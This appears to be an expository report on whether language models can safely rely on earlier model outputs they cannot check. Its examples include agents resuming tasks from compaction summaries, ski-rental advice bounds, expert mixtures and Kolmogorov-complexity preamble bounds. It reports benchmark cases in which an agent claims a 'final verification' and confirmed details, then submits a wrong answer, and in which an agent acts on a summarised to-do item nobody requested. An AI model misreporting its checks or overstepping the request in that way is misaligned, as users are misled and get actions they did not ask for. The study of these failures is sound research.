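# Whether language models can safely condition on earlier model outputs they cannot verify

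## What it means to rely on an output that cannot be checked

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text in its input. Often another model, or an earlier run of the same model, wrote part of that input. This section calls such text "supplied output". It may be a summary of earlier work, a program, a proposed answer, some unfinished reasoning, or a preamble, which is a string placed before the task. A model conditions on supplied output when it predicts or acts with that text in its input, without any change to its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour). Judging whether this is safe is fairly easy if the model can check the text first. Often it can't, and no single theory covers that situation. The useful results are scattered across learning theory, the theory of computation and experiments on current models.

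### A task resumed from a summary

The problem comes up constantly with agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. A long task fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model writes a short summary of the history and the work continues from that summary. *RECAP* (2026), a study of agents trained to work this way, prompts the model to "write a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task". The software then keeps only the task, the summary and the latest step in the input. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long runs and no longer a last resort.

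*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows one such handover in detail. The agent had to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name, in a town whose history goes back to the second half of the 19th century. After ten rounds of searching, it came across Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which formed in 1991 from St Ann's College and a Christian Brothers' school. The merger and its date fitted the puzzle, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew and Warrnambool is older than the town described. In the original run, the agent passed over Emmanuel and, 31 actions later, found the right answer, the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy in Springs, South Africa.

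The researchers then went back to the tenth round, had twelve models each summarise the history in about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue from each summary. GLM 5.3 Flash put Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent that read this wrote that it was doing a final verification and that the details were confirmed, then submitted St Ann's College on its second action. Summaries that recorded the doubt about the Hebrew name led to longer searches, most of which still ended on another school that didn't fit. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those runs the agent had happened to find a web page that reproduced the puzzle. The damage came from what the summarisers added, as hardly anything important was missing from the summaries. They added a verdict on Emmanuel and the idea that the town had seen a gold rush. The agent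 itself had introduced the gold rush in its second round of searching and kept typing it into later queries, and every summariser then passed it on as if it were part of the puzzle.

This agent could have caught both mistakes. It still had the puzzle in its input and a working search engine, so it could test part of the summary. Other recipients can check more or less than this. Some find out the truth later, as with a forecast, and can learn which sources to trust. Others can neither test the text now nor find out afterwards. The guarantees a method can offer depend heavily on which of these situations applies.

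Without compaction, the agent had solved each of the benchmark's 200 tasks three times out of three. After compaction, its success rate averaged 56.7%, and it reached 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The summaries probably don't account for the whole drop. Because the tasks were picked for three straight successes, the agent would do somewhat worse on a fresh run anyway, and Chen and colleagues allowed it only as many further actions as the original run had needed.

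### What each kind of text can get wrong

A summary can omit, alter or add information, and these errors have different consequences. Among the failed runs in *CompAct-Bench*, those where the summary omitted something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. When the summariser had distorted a goal or constraint, the agent was 10.5 points more likely to commit to something it had not verified.

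Additions are common because the people who write compaction prompts ask for them. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 such prompts and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps, which the summariser has to make up from its own reading of the task. In one of their runs, a user wanted to send a friend, Leslie, some film titles "as per their request". The summariser turned this into a to-do item to send Leslie the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including those Leslie had not asked for. After compaction, the agent cannot tell such an entry from a recorded fact. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced back, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and tool outputs supported only 4 of those entries. Because they traced only failed runs, the count does not show how often an unsupported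 entry is harmful. Their summaries contained about four unsupported pieces of reasoning each.

A program can be right on every input tried so far and wrong on the next, or it can run forever. A bare answer can fail only by being wrong, but it comes without the working that might reveal the error. In partial reasoning, an early step may be wrong while every later step is sound. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this a cascade error in *LongDS-Bench*, a benchmark of long data analyses, and it was the largest class among the errors they tied to the length of the task. A preamble need not contain any claim. It may be an instruction or a string of symbols, which can't be false but can still do harm by leading the model to predict the wrong kind of continuation.

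### Why checking fails

Whether an output can be verified depends on the recipient as well as the output. An output is unverifiable for a recipient that lacks the information, time or computation to check it. This happens in four common ways.

A model may be unable to check an earlier output because the evidence behind it is gone. *KVMem* (2026) points out that compaction loses information, so two different histories can produce the same summary, which then cannot settle any question on which they differ. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of coin tosses. A 100-bit summary can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, but 101 tosses have 2¹⁰¹ possible outcomes, so some sequences must share a summary whatever method the summariser uses. A reader with only the summary can check little beyond whether it is internally consistent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline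 in which a reviewing model without the source documents approves a cost figure of 71.2 billion dollars when the true figure is 63.1 billion.

Sometimes the evidence exists, but checking an output against it costs too much. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Compaction Theory* that most agents keep the raw history in storage. They calculate the price of rereading a history of 800,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and writing a summary of 100,000. At the rates for Claude Fable 5, reading the history costs 8 dollars and writing the summary costs 5, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. These figures are for a single query, and an agent may call the model dozens of times to deal with one message from its user.

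Other outputs, such as forecasts, have no ground truth yet. This is partly true of summaries too, because a summariser has to choose what to keep without knowing which questions will come up, and whether it kept enough is not settled until someone asks them. In Tirmazi and colleagues' model, the summariser commits to a summary before the query arrives. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a given set of queries within a given error is exactly as long as the shortest message that someone who holds the history must send to someone who holds the query. That length is already known for many sets of queries.

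The last obstacle is undecidability, which applies to programs. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs, a result now called Rice's theorem. "Squares its input" is such a property. If a checker could always recognise it, we could use the checker to find out whether any program *a* stops on an input *i*. We would write a new program that first runs *a* on *i* and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input if and only if *a* stops on *i*. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that.

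The theorem shows that no single method can check every program, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular one. A recipient may be able to prove that the program is correct, require its author to supply a proof, or accept only programs written in a restricted language where checking is possible. It can also run the program. If a supposed squaring program returns 10 for the input 3, that one run shows the program is wrong. Passing a thousand test inputs shows only that the program is right on those inputs, and a run that hasn't stopped after an hour doesn't show whether the program will ever stop.

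### Three standards of safety

So suppose the recipient can't check. What would it mean to use the text safely anyway? Computer scientists who study algorithms with unreliable hints have worked on a clean version of this question for some years. They call the hint advice, or a prediction, and they measure an algorithm by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) gives each algorithm two scores, one for advice that is always right and one for advice that may be wrong. The survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, sets out three standards:

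- Robustness: the ratio stays below some fixed number r however wrong the advice is. If r is close to what an algorithm without advice achieves, the recipient never does much worse than by ignoring the text.
- Consistency: the ratio stays below a number c when the advice is correct. With c near 1, the recipient does nearly as well as by trusting a text that is right.
- Smoothness: the ratio stays below a bound that rises with the size of the error, so that a slightly wrong text does limited harm.

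The standard toy problem is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and 100 to buy, and you have a forecast but don't know how many days you will ski. You can follow the forecast fully, buying at once if it predicts at least 100 days and otherwise renting throughout. You can ignore it and buy on day 100, which is the best fixed rule without advice. Or you can rely on it partly, buying on day 50 if it predicts a long season and on day 200 if it predicts a short one.

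| Policy | Worst ratio, forecast right | Worst ratio, forecast wrong | Standard it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the forecast | 1 | no limit | robustness |
| Ignore the forecast | about 2 | about 2 | consistency |
| Lean on it halfway | at most 1.5 | at most 3 | neither, at these values |

Blind trust puts no limit on your costs, because a forecast of a short season can keep you renting forever. Blanket refusal is never a disaster, but it gives up the whole value of a good forecast. The halfway rule has better consistency than refusal but a worse worst-case guarantee, 3 against 2, and you have to decide how far to lean on the forecast before you know how good it is. The rule's performance also worsens gradually as the forecast error grows. By the bound that Zhao and colleagues report, a forecast that is ten days off, in a season where perfect foresight would cost 100, raises the guarantee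 from 1.5 to 1.7. However, *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that in some problems the best available pairs of consistency and robustness come at the expense of this smoothness.

Applying these standards to language models takes some care. The error in a forecast of ski days is the number of days it is off, but free text has no agreed measure of error, and without one the third standard has no definite meaning. Zhao and colleagues insist that no guarantee of this kind extends to a language model's free text without a new model and a new proof.

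One can still measure against the standards, and *CompAct-Bench* includes a test of the first, that relying on an output should be no worse than ignoring it. In some runs of its coding tasks, the agent continued from the partly finished code alone, with neither history nor summary. A quarter of the way into the task, it succeeded 66.7% of the time without a summary and 64.0% with one, on average over the twelve summarisers. At the halfway point the summary helped, with 72.7% success against 58.1% without it, and at three quarters it helped about as much. With about 32 tasks at each point, the small early deficit could well be chance, but evidently one can't assume that the first standard is met.

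### Log loss, regret and prior probability

Much of the theory concerns recipients that state probabilities. These are usually scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model loses 0.15 bits if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it gave it 0.1. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident wrong prediction can incur a very large loss.

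Regret is a predictor's total loss minus the total loss of a chosen comparison predictor. Suppose a recipient gets supplied answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and nine are right. A predictor that ignores the supplied answers and always assigns probability 0.5 loses 10 bits. One that trusts them, assigning each a probability of 0.9, loses 4.69. A cautious recipient that assigns each 0.7 loses 6.37, so its regret is 1.68 bits against the trusting predictor and −3.63 against the one that ignores them. If only one of the ten supplied answers is right, the cautious recipient loses 16.15 bits, a regret of 6.15 against ignoring the answers, and the trusting predictor loses just over 30. Small regret against ignoring the answers is another form of the robustness standard, and small regret against trusting them is consistency. Fixed caution achieves neither very well. A mixture predictor, which averages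 several predictors and weights each by its past success, does better if the recipient receives the correct answer after each question. If it never receives the correct answers, the regret still has a definite value, but the recipient can't compute it or learn from it.

The reader is then left with the prior probability, the probability a claim gets before any evidence specific to it. Min and Chen report figures that help estimate it. They had an automatic judge look for a source for each of 26,881 summary entries, in the tools' outputs or the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and codes, and for 86.1% of entries listed as pending user requests. A reader who knows only an entry's heading might therefore assign a probability of 0.97 that an identifier has a source and 0.14 that a pending request does. If the reader also has a rough check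 that passes 90% of sourced entries and 30% of unsourced ones, a pass raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.33. The priors are rough because the judge errs towards finding no source and the figures cover one summarising tool on one benchmark. An entry with a source can also still be wrong.

### Conditioning and training

This discussion concerns text in a model's input. Training on earlier outputs differs because it changes the weights. Removing a bad summary from the input also removes its influence on the next prediction, except through anything the model has already written or done because of it. The effect of a bad training example is harder to remove. Some systems both condition on earlier outputs and train on them. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewards a model for finishing tasks and applies that reward to the summaries it writes along the way. Training this skill is worthwhile because changing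 only the model that wrote the summaries, while keeping the same agent, made a large difference to how many coding tasks succeeded. This training requires tasks whose outcomes can be scored. In ordinary use, an agent that later picks up a summary has no such score and may be unable to check the summary it conditions on.

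## Hedging between the supplied output and one's own prediction

A recipient that can't check a supplied output may still get the right answer after each prediction it makes. This happens with daily forecasts, and it can happen in an agent's work if a test or a tool result shows how each step turned out. The recipient then doesn't need to decide in advance how far to trust the output. It can run two predictors side by side, one that follows the output and one that ignores it, and shift weight towards whichever has done better. With a language model, the two could be the same model with and without the supplied output in its input, which requires two runs per prediction.

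### Averaging two predictors

The recipient gives the advice a starting weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives its own predictor a weight of 1 − w. In each round, it states the weighted average of the two predictors' probabilities. Once the outcome is known, the recipient multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that the predictor gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This update applies Bayes' rule to the question of which predictor to believe.

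The guarantee has a short proof. Let A be the probability that the advice gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, which is the product of its probabilities in the separate rounds, and let B be the same product for the recipient's own predictor. Under the updating rule, the mixture gives the sequence a probability of wA + (1 − w)B. Neither part can be negative, so this is at least wA and also at least (1 − w)B. Taking negative logarithms turns the products into sums of log losses and gives two bounds that hold together:

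- the mixture's total loss is at most the advice's total loss plus ln(1/w);
- the mixture's total loss is at most the own predictor's total loss plus ln(1/(1 − w)).

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) gives this argument for any number of predictors. It assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, and the proof holds even when the predictors are jointly chosen to make the task as hard as possible.

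This example uses 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and w = 1/2. The recipient's own predictor assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.6 every time. The advice assigns it 0.9 when right and 0.1 when wrong. The table shows total losses in nats (natural-logarithm units, each about 1.44 bits).

| Predictor | Advice always right | Right 900 times | Right 800 times | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 105.4 | 325.1 | 544.8 | 2,302.6 |
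| Own predictor | 510.8 | 510.8 | 510.8 | 510.8 |
| Mixture, at most | 106.1 | 325.8 | 511.5 | 511.5 |
| Fixed half-and-half average | 287.7 | 363.9 | 440.1 | 1,049.8 |

The mixture never loses more than 0.69 nats beyond the better of its two parts, because the weights change quickly. Starting from 0.5, the advice's weight rises to 0.6 after one right answer and to 0.98 after ten in a row. From the same starting point, it falls to 0.14 after one wrong answer and below 0.005 after three in a row. If the advice is always wrong, the recipient incurs 0.54 of its 0.69 nats of extra loss in the first round.

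The bottom row is for a recipient that gives the two probabilities equal weight in every round. With bad advice, it loses more than twice as much as it would have lost alone. But when the advice is right 800 times, it does better than everything else in the table, because it gains from the advice in those 800 rounds and its own predictor limits its losses in the other 200. The mixture can't do this because it ends up with nearly all its weight on one predictor, and it never does better than the best predictor it contains.

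A recipient that distrusts the advice can give it a low starting weight, w. With w = 0.01, the mixture loses at most 0.01 nats more than the recipient would have lost alone, and at most 4.6 nats more than the advice. Over 1,000 rounds, 4.6 nats is small compared with the benefit of good advice, but over ten rounds it would cancel the whole benefit, since ten right answers gain only 4.1 nats here.

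The example assumed that the advice came with a stated confidence. A bare answer doesn't, so the recipient has to learn how reliable the source is. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, study a predictor that sees an extra item before each outcome, here the supplied answer. In the simplest case, it counts how often the truth was "yes" after a supplied "yes" and, separately, after a supplied "no". If a supplied "yes" has been right seven times out of eight, the next one gets a probability of (7 + ½)/(8 + 1), or 0.83. Over 1,000 rounds, the predictor's total log-loss is on average at most 6.4 nats higher than if it had known the source's true reliability from the start. The recipient can benefit even from a source that is always wrong, because it learns to predict the opposite. If the supplied text has 16 candidate readings, hedging across all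 of them adds 2.8 nats to this bound. These bounds assume that the source's reliability stays the same.

### When the recipient has to pick one

An agent that must run one command can't average two commands, but it can choose between them at random. Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm sets the probabilities for this choice. It applies to losses between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each predictor's weight is e^(−ηL), where L is the predictor's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. In each round, the recipient follows one predictor, chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

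The recipient has to choose randomly between the supplied output and its own prediction. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes a proof that any deterministic rule for picking between two predictors can be wrong in all 1,000 rounds while the better predictor is wrong in at most 500. An opponent who knows the rule can work out which predictor the recipient will follow next, then make that one wrong and the other right.

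With K predictors and T rounds, Hedge's expected regret against the best predictor is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8. A small η makes the first term large because the weights are slow to leave a bad predictor, and a large η makes the second term large because the weights overreact to each loss. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives the bound *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports, √((T/2) ln K). For two predictors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the bound is 18.6. The recipient should therefore expect at most 18.6 more mistakes than the better predictor makes, or fewer than two per hundred rounds. (Some textbook proofs are looser. The one in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) would give 37.2.)

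Under log loss, the extra loss stayed at 0.69 nats however long the sequence. Here it grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. The extra loss per round falls as the sequence gets longer, but a long agent task may contain only ten decisions that depend on a given summary. For ten rounds, the bound is 1.9 extra mistakes, or nearly one for every five decisions.

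A stronger assumption can reduce the figure. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, assumes that one of the candidate predictors gives the true probabilities. The recipient mixes the candidates and takes whichever action has the lowest expected loss under the mixture. With two candidates that start with equal weights, it should expect at most 1.4 more mistakes than a recipient that knew the true probabilities if the informed recipient would make none, at most 6 more if it would make 10, and at most 17.4 more if it would make 100. The assumption may not hold in the setting of this report, since the advice and the recipient's own predictor may both be wrong about the probabilities.

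Both bounds concern averages, but safety may require a guarantee that holds in nearly every run. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, derive such a guarantee for random outcomes when the recipient predicts from a stand-in for the outcomes' true distribution. If the regret is allowed to exceed the bound in a fraction δ of runs, the bound grows in proportion to 1/√δ. Reducing the allowed failures from one run in a hundred to one in ten thousand therefore makes the bound ten times as large, and they prove that this dependence on δ can't be improved without further assumptions. The log-loss bound for the mixture needs no such correction because it holds for every sequence.

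### Advice that goes bad

Suppose the advice is right for 500 rounds and wrong for the next 500, as can happen with a summary if the project it describes changes halfway through. By round 500, the ordinary mixture has almost no weight left on the recipient's own predictor, and the advice must be wrong about 113 times before the two weights are equal again. The mixture's total loss is 511.5 nats, so it gains nothing from the good half of the advice. A recipient that followed the advice for exactly the first 500 rounds and then used its own predictor would have lost 308.1 nats.

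Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the recipient with the best way of cutting the sequence into segments and following one predictor in each. Their Fixed Share algorithm adds one step to the mixture. After each update, the recipient pools a small fraction α of every weight and divides the pool equally among the predictors, which keeps any predictor's weight from shrinking toward zero. With α = 0.001 in the example, the recipient's own predictor regains the majority after four wrong answers, compared with about 113 without this step.

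For k predictors, t rounds and m segments, Koolen and de Rooij bound the extra loss by

m ln k + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (t − m) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first term accounts for uncertainty about which predictor is best in each segment, and the other two for uncertainty about when the switches occur. With two predictors, one switch and α = 0.001, the three terms total 9.3 nats, so the recipient loses at most 317.4 nats, compared with 511.5 for the ordinary mixture.

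Each further switch adds about 7.6 nats to the bound. Following the advice saves about 0.41 nats per round while it is right, so it has to stay right for about 38 rounds to offset switching to it and back. A source that is right for ten rounds and wrong for the next ten is therefore not worth tracking with this method.

The recipient has to choose α before the advice's failure rate is known. In this example, setting α too low does little harm, since the bound is still only 15.2 nats at one in a million. At 0.1, the bound rises to 109 nats because the recipient keeps returning weight to the predictor that is doing worse. Koolen and de Rooij describe versions that learn α from the data or lower it over time.

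### One forecast for one season

Ski rental is harder because the skier buys only once. The prices are again 1 a day to rent and 100 to buy. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) expresses trust in the forecast as a number λ between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean more trust. If the forecast is for at least 100 days, the skier buys on day 100λ. Otherwise the skier waits until day 100/λ to buy. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong it is.

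With λ = 0.2, the skier trusts the forecast more than under the halfway rule of the previous section. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier rents for 19 days, buys on day 20, and pays 119 in total. If the season is long, the best possible cost is 100, so the ratio of the skier's cost to the best possible is 1.19. If the season ends on day 20, renting throughout would have cost 20, and the ratio is 5.95. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier rents until day 500, which is optimal if the forecast is correct. But if the season does last 500 days, the skier pays 599 instead of 100. The guarantees are 1.2 for consistency and 6 for robustness, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the halfway rule. Choosing the purchase day at random, with later days more likely, improves both on average, to about 1.10 and 5.84.

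Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, prove that no cleverer rule can avoid the trade-off. Suppose a deterministic rule guarantees a ratio of 1.2 when the forecast is right, and the forecast is for a very long season. The rule must buy by day 21, because any later purchase would bring the total above 120. But the season could end on the day of the purchase. If that is day 21, the skier has paid 120 when renting throughout would have cost 21, a ratio of 5.7. This ratio approaches 6 as the price of the skis rises. Wei and Zhang prove a matching limit for rules that choose the day at random.

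This is a much worse tradeoff than in the mixture, where a sceptical recipient lost 4.6 nats once and then got nearly the full benefit of good advice. That recipient could test the advice over many rounds. The skier learns each morning only that the season hasn't ended, and may have spent most of the money by the time the forecast proves wrong. Someone who skis for many seasons can do better, because *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows how to tune λ from one season to the next while also learning to forecast.

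### A construction that works for many problems

Most researchers who study algorithms with predictions design a new method for each problem. In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) propose one method that applies to almost any existing algorithm. In their model, an algorithm receives a series of requests and must answer each one immediately. Each request comes with a suggested answer. With probability β, an adversary who knows the whole series chooses the suggestion. Otherwise, the suggestion is the best answer.

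In the simple "drop or trust blindly" method, the recipient starts with an algorithm that works without advice. At each request, it follows the suggestion with probability τ and otherwise does what the algorithm would have done. It follows only suggestions that the original algorithm might have chosen itself.

One test of the idea is caching, where a computer keeps k pages in fast memory, has to fetch any other page it needs, and has to evict a page whenever the memory is full. A suggestion about which page to evict is good if it picks the one that the computer will need again last. With k = 100 and no advice, the original algorithm makes at most 10.4 times the minimum number of fetches. With advice and τ = 1/2, that bound becomes 4 times the minimum if every suggestion is good, 8 if half are bad, and 20.7 if all are bad. By these bounds, using the advice gives a better guarantee than ignoring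 it until about 61% of the suggestions are bad. Raising τ to 0.9 lowers the bound for all-good advice to 2.2 but raises the bound for all-bad advice to 100.

In another of their problems, items arrive one at a time, and the recipient must immediately and permanently pair each with a free partner. The original algorithm guarantees 63% of the largest possible number of pairs. With τ = 1/2, good suggestions raise this to 79%. Even if every suggestion is bad, the recipient still makes half the maximum, because it never leaves an item unpaired while it has a free partner, whatever the suggestions. Much of this protection comes from the restriction to answers the original algorithm might have given. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be to follow a summary's instructions blindly some of the time, but only within a set of actions it already knows to be tolerable.

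The guarantees hold over any stretch of requests, so they still apply if the source's accuracy changes. Dallot and colleagues note that their model treats each suggestion as good or bad independently of the others. They also note that it counts errors without regard to severity, which makes it a poor fit for one-off problems such as ski rental. The independence assumption matters for summaries, where one invented detail can affect many later steps, as the gold rush did in the *CompAct-Bench* run. When errors cluster like this, the worst-case figures still apply, but the figures for a source that is, say, 10% bad don't.

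### Where the guarantees stop

All these methods depend on spreading risk over many rounds, so they lose their value when a single choice decides everything. For one round and two predictors, the Hedge bound is 0.59 on a scale where the worst possible result is 1. Tossing a coin to decide which predictor to follow guarantees 0.5, which is better. Hedge's 18.6 is also measured in units of the largest loss a round can bring. If one wrong command could delete a database, and that would be as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the bound for 1,000 rounds becomes 186,000 ordinary mistakes, which would allow the recipient to lose the database eighteen times.

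Being able to undo or interrupt a choice helps a great deal, as an example from scheduling shows. A machine has to run ten jobs of unknown length, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their finishing times. Nine of the jobs take a minute and one takes 1,000 minutes. If the machine can't interrupt a job and starts with the long one, the sum is 10,045 minutes, compared with 1,054 for the best order. Wei and Zhang observe that no algorithm can guarantee anything useful when jobs can't be interrupted. If they can be, the machine can share its time equally among all the remaining jobs, and the sum is 1,099 minutes. This reveals which job is long while adding only 45 minutes to the best possible sum. An agent that works on a copy of the files, or asks before it deletes anything, gets a similar benefit.

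The second condition is feedback about the outcomes. Without it, the recipient cannot update the weights and is left with the fixed average in the bottom row of the table. When the advice is always wrong, that average loses 539 nats more over 1,000 rounds than the recipient would have lost alone, and the gap grows with every round. The recipient could limit this loss by starting with a very small w, but then it would gain almost nothing from good advice. To do better, it needs other evidence about the source, such as the results of testing the advice on a sample of cases.

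Late feedback is less harmful. If each outcome arrives ten rounds late, the recipient can keep eleven separate mixtures and use them in turn, updating each one on all its earlier outcomes before using it again. The extra loss is then at most eleven times 0.69, or 7.6 nats. If feedback comes only at the end of a task, every prediction would need its own mixture, so the feedback is no help during the task.

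Hedge requires more feedback than an agent usually gets. Updating both weights requires each predictor's loss, including that of the predictor the agent didn't follow. An agent that carries out a summary's instruction sees the result, but it can often only guess how its own plan would have gone.

Finally, the recipient's choices may change what happens next. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) states the usual assumption for Hedge, that the rewards of every option are fixed before the first round, so the algorithm's choices don't affect which option is best. Frey and colleagues also assume that the predictions don't influence the outcomes. Hutter makes the same assumption and illustrates it with a weather forecast, where taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. He noted in 2001 that loss bounds had yet to be proved for agents that do influence their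 surroundings.

The mixture bound holds even here, because its algebra applies to whatever sequence occurs. But regret on that sequence may no longer measure what the recipient cares about. For example, an agent might follow a summary's instruction in the first round and overwrite the only copy of its data. It then fails in every later round, whether it follows the summary or its own judgement. Because both predictors lose equally in those rounds, the agent's regret is at most 1, even though it would have lost almost nothing if it had ignored the summary at the start.

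## What summaries, programs and preambles do to an ideal predictor

The mixtures in the previous section average two predictors. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed averaging every predictor that a computer can run, with more weight on those that have short programs. Nobody can build the result, but it makes a good test case, because unverified text that could badly mislead a predictor with unlimited computing time and every hypothesis to start from would probably mislead weaker recipients too. No text can raise this predictor's total log loss by much, but the proof relies on assumptions that real recipients fail to meet in several ways.

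### Shortest programs and the universal predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. A universal computer is one that can run any program. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the computer can tell where each one ends. A string of 10,000 zeros has a small K because a short loop prints it. Most strings of 10,000 bits have a K of about 10,000 or slightly more, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one computer imitate the other.

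If the computer reads coin tosses in place of a program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A given program of k bits turns up with probability 2^(−k), so short programs contribute most of the probability. After a string y, the universal predictor gives x the probability M(x|y) = M(yx)/M(y), where yx means y followed by x. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) uses this definition and recalls M's main property, which is that, up to a constant factor, M gives every string at least the probability that any computable predictor gives it. M's log loss, measured in bits throughout this section, therefore exceeds that of a computable predictor μ by at most K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of μ's shortest program. If that program is 500 bits long, the excess is at most 500 bits plus a constant over a sequence of any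 length.

### Reference material and evidence

There are two ways to give such a predictor a text y, and they have different effects.

One way to give a predictor a text y is to supply it as an auxiliary input, which programs may read. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x with y available. It is at most K(x) plus a constant, because a program can ignore y. Similarly, let M_y be the universal predictor whose programs can read y. If y is false or useless, M_y needs at most a constant number of bits more than M to encode x, while if y contains x, M_y saves nearly all the bits M would need.

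The other way is to treat y as an observed prefix, the first part of the sequence that the predictor has to continue, which gives M(x|y). Programs whose output doesn't begin with y drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Whether y is true makes no difference. If y is a false summary, the predictor still keeps the programs that print it and bases its prediction on how they continue.

After seeing 10,000 zeros as a prefix, the universal predictor gives a very low probability to a 1, since few short programs print exactly that many zeros and then change. But if the zeros are only an auxiliary input, a program that prints 1 without reading anything keeps its weight, so the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed level however many zeros there are. The predictor can get hypotheses from auxiliary input but can't use it to rule any out. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) make the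 general point in a footnote to their survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, that if all past observations become auxiliary input, nothing guarantees correct prediction, even with unlimited time.

A language model receives its instructions, its summary and its own past output as one stretch of text to continue. This text is formally a prefix, so prefixes are the case to worry about.

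### The price of an arbitrary preamble

Suppose an adversary chooses a preamble y to place before the data x. What is the most that y can add to the loss on x?

The first step looks for a program that treats y as junk. It contains the shortest program for y, prints y, and then passes the remaining coin tosses to the universal computer as if nothing had happened. Its existence means that

M(yx) ≥ 2^(−K(y)−c₁) · M(x),

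where c₁ is the length of the instructions for doing this. The loss on x after y is −log M(yx) + log M(y), so it is at most

−log M(x) + [K(y) + log M(y)] + c₁.

K(y) alone could be about 10,000 bits for a 10,000-bit preamble, but the negative term log M(y) nearly cancels it. The predictor already incurred most of that loss while reading y.

The second step shows how nearly. Give every string y the weight M(y) · 2^(−K(|y|)), where |y| is its length. The values of M over all strings of one length add up to at most 1. So do the values 2^(−K(n)) over all lengths n, by Kraft's inequality, which holds for any set of self-delimiting programs. The weights therefore add up to at most 1 as well, and a computer can approximate each of them from below. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves the coding theorem, which says that for any weights of this kind K(y)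 is at most the negative logarithm of y's weight plus a constant. Here that gives

K(y) ≤ −log M(y) + K(|y|) + c₂.

Putting the steps together, with c for c₁ + c₂,

−log M(x|y) ≤ −log M(x) + K(|y|) + c.

The bound holds for every preamble and every continuation, whatever their source. Gács also gives K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n, up to a constant, which is about 21 bits for n = 10,000 and 29 bits for n = 1,000,000. An adversary who writes a 10,000-bit preamble can therefore raise the total loss on everything that follows by at most 21 bits plus c, and one who writes a million bits can raise it by at most 29 bits plus c.

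The K(|y|) term arises because the predictor has to work out where the preamble ends. If every preamble ended with a marker that appeared nowhere inside it, no marked preamble could be the beginning of another. Their values of M would then add up to at most 1 without the length factor, and only the constant would remain. Without a marker, the length term is needed. For example, when a 1 follows n zeros, the loss on that 1 is about K(n), which is close to its upper limit for most n.

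The ideal predictor also keeps the benefit of good text. If the program in the first step may also read y after printing it, the same argument gives −log M(x|y) ≤ −log M_y(x) + K(|y|) + c, so observing y is almost as good as being able to consult it. In the terms of the first section, the ideal predictor is both robust and consistent to within the same 21 bits plus c, without a setting for how far to trust the text.

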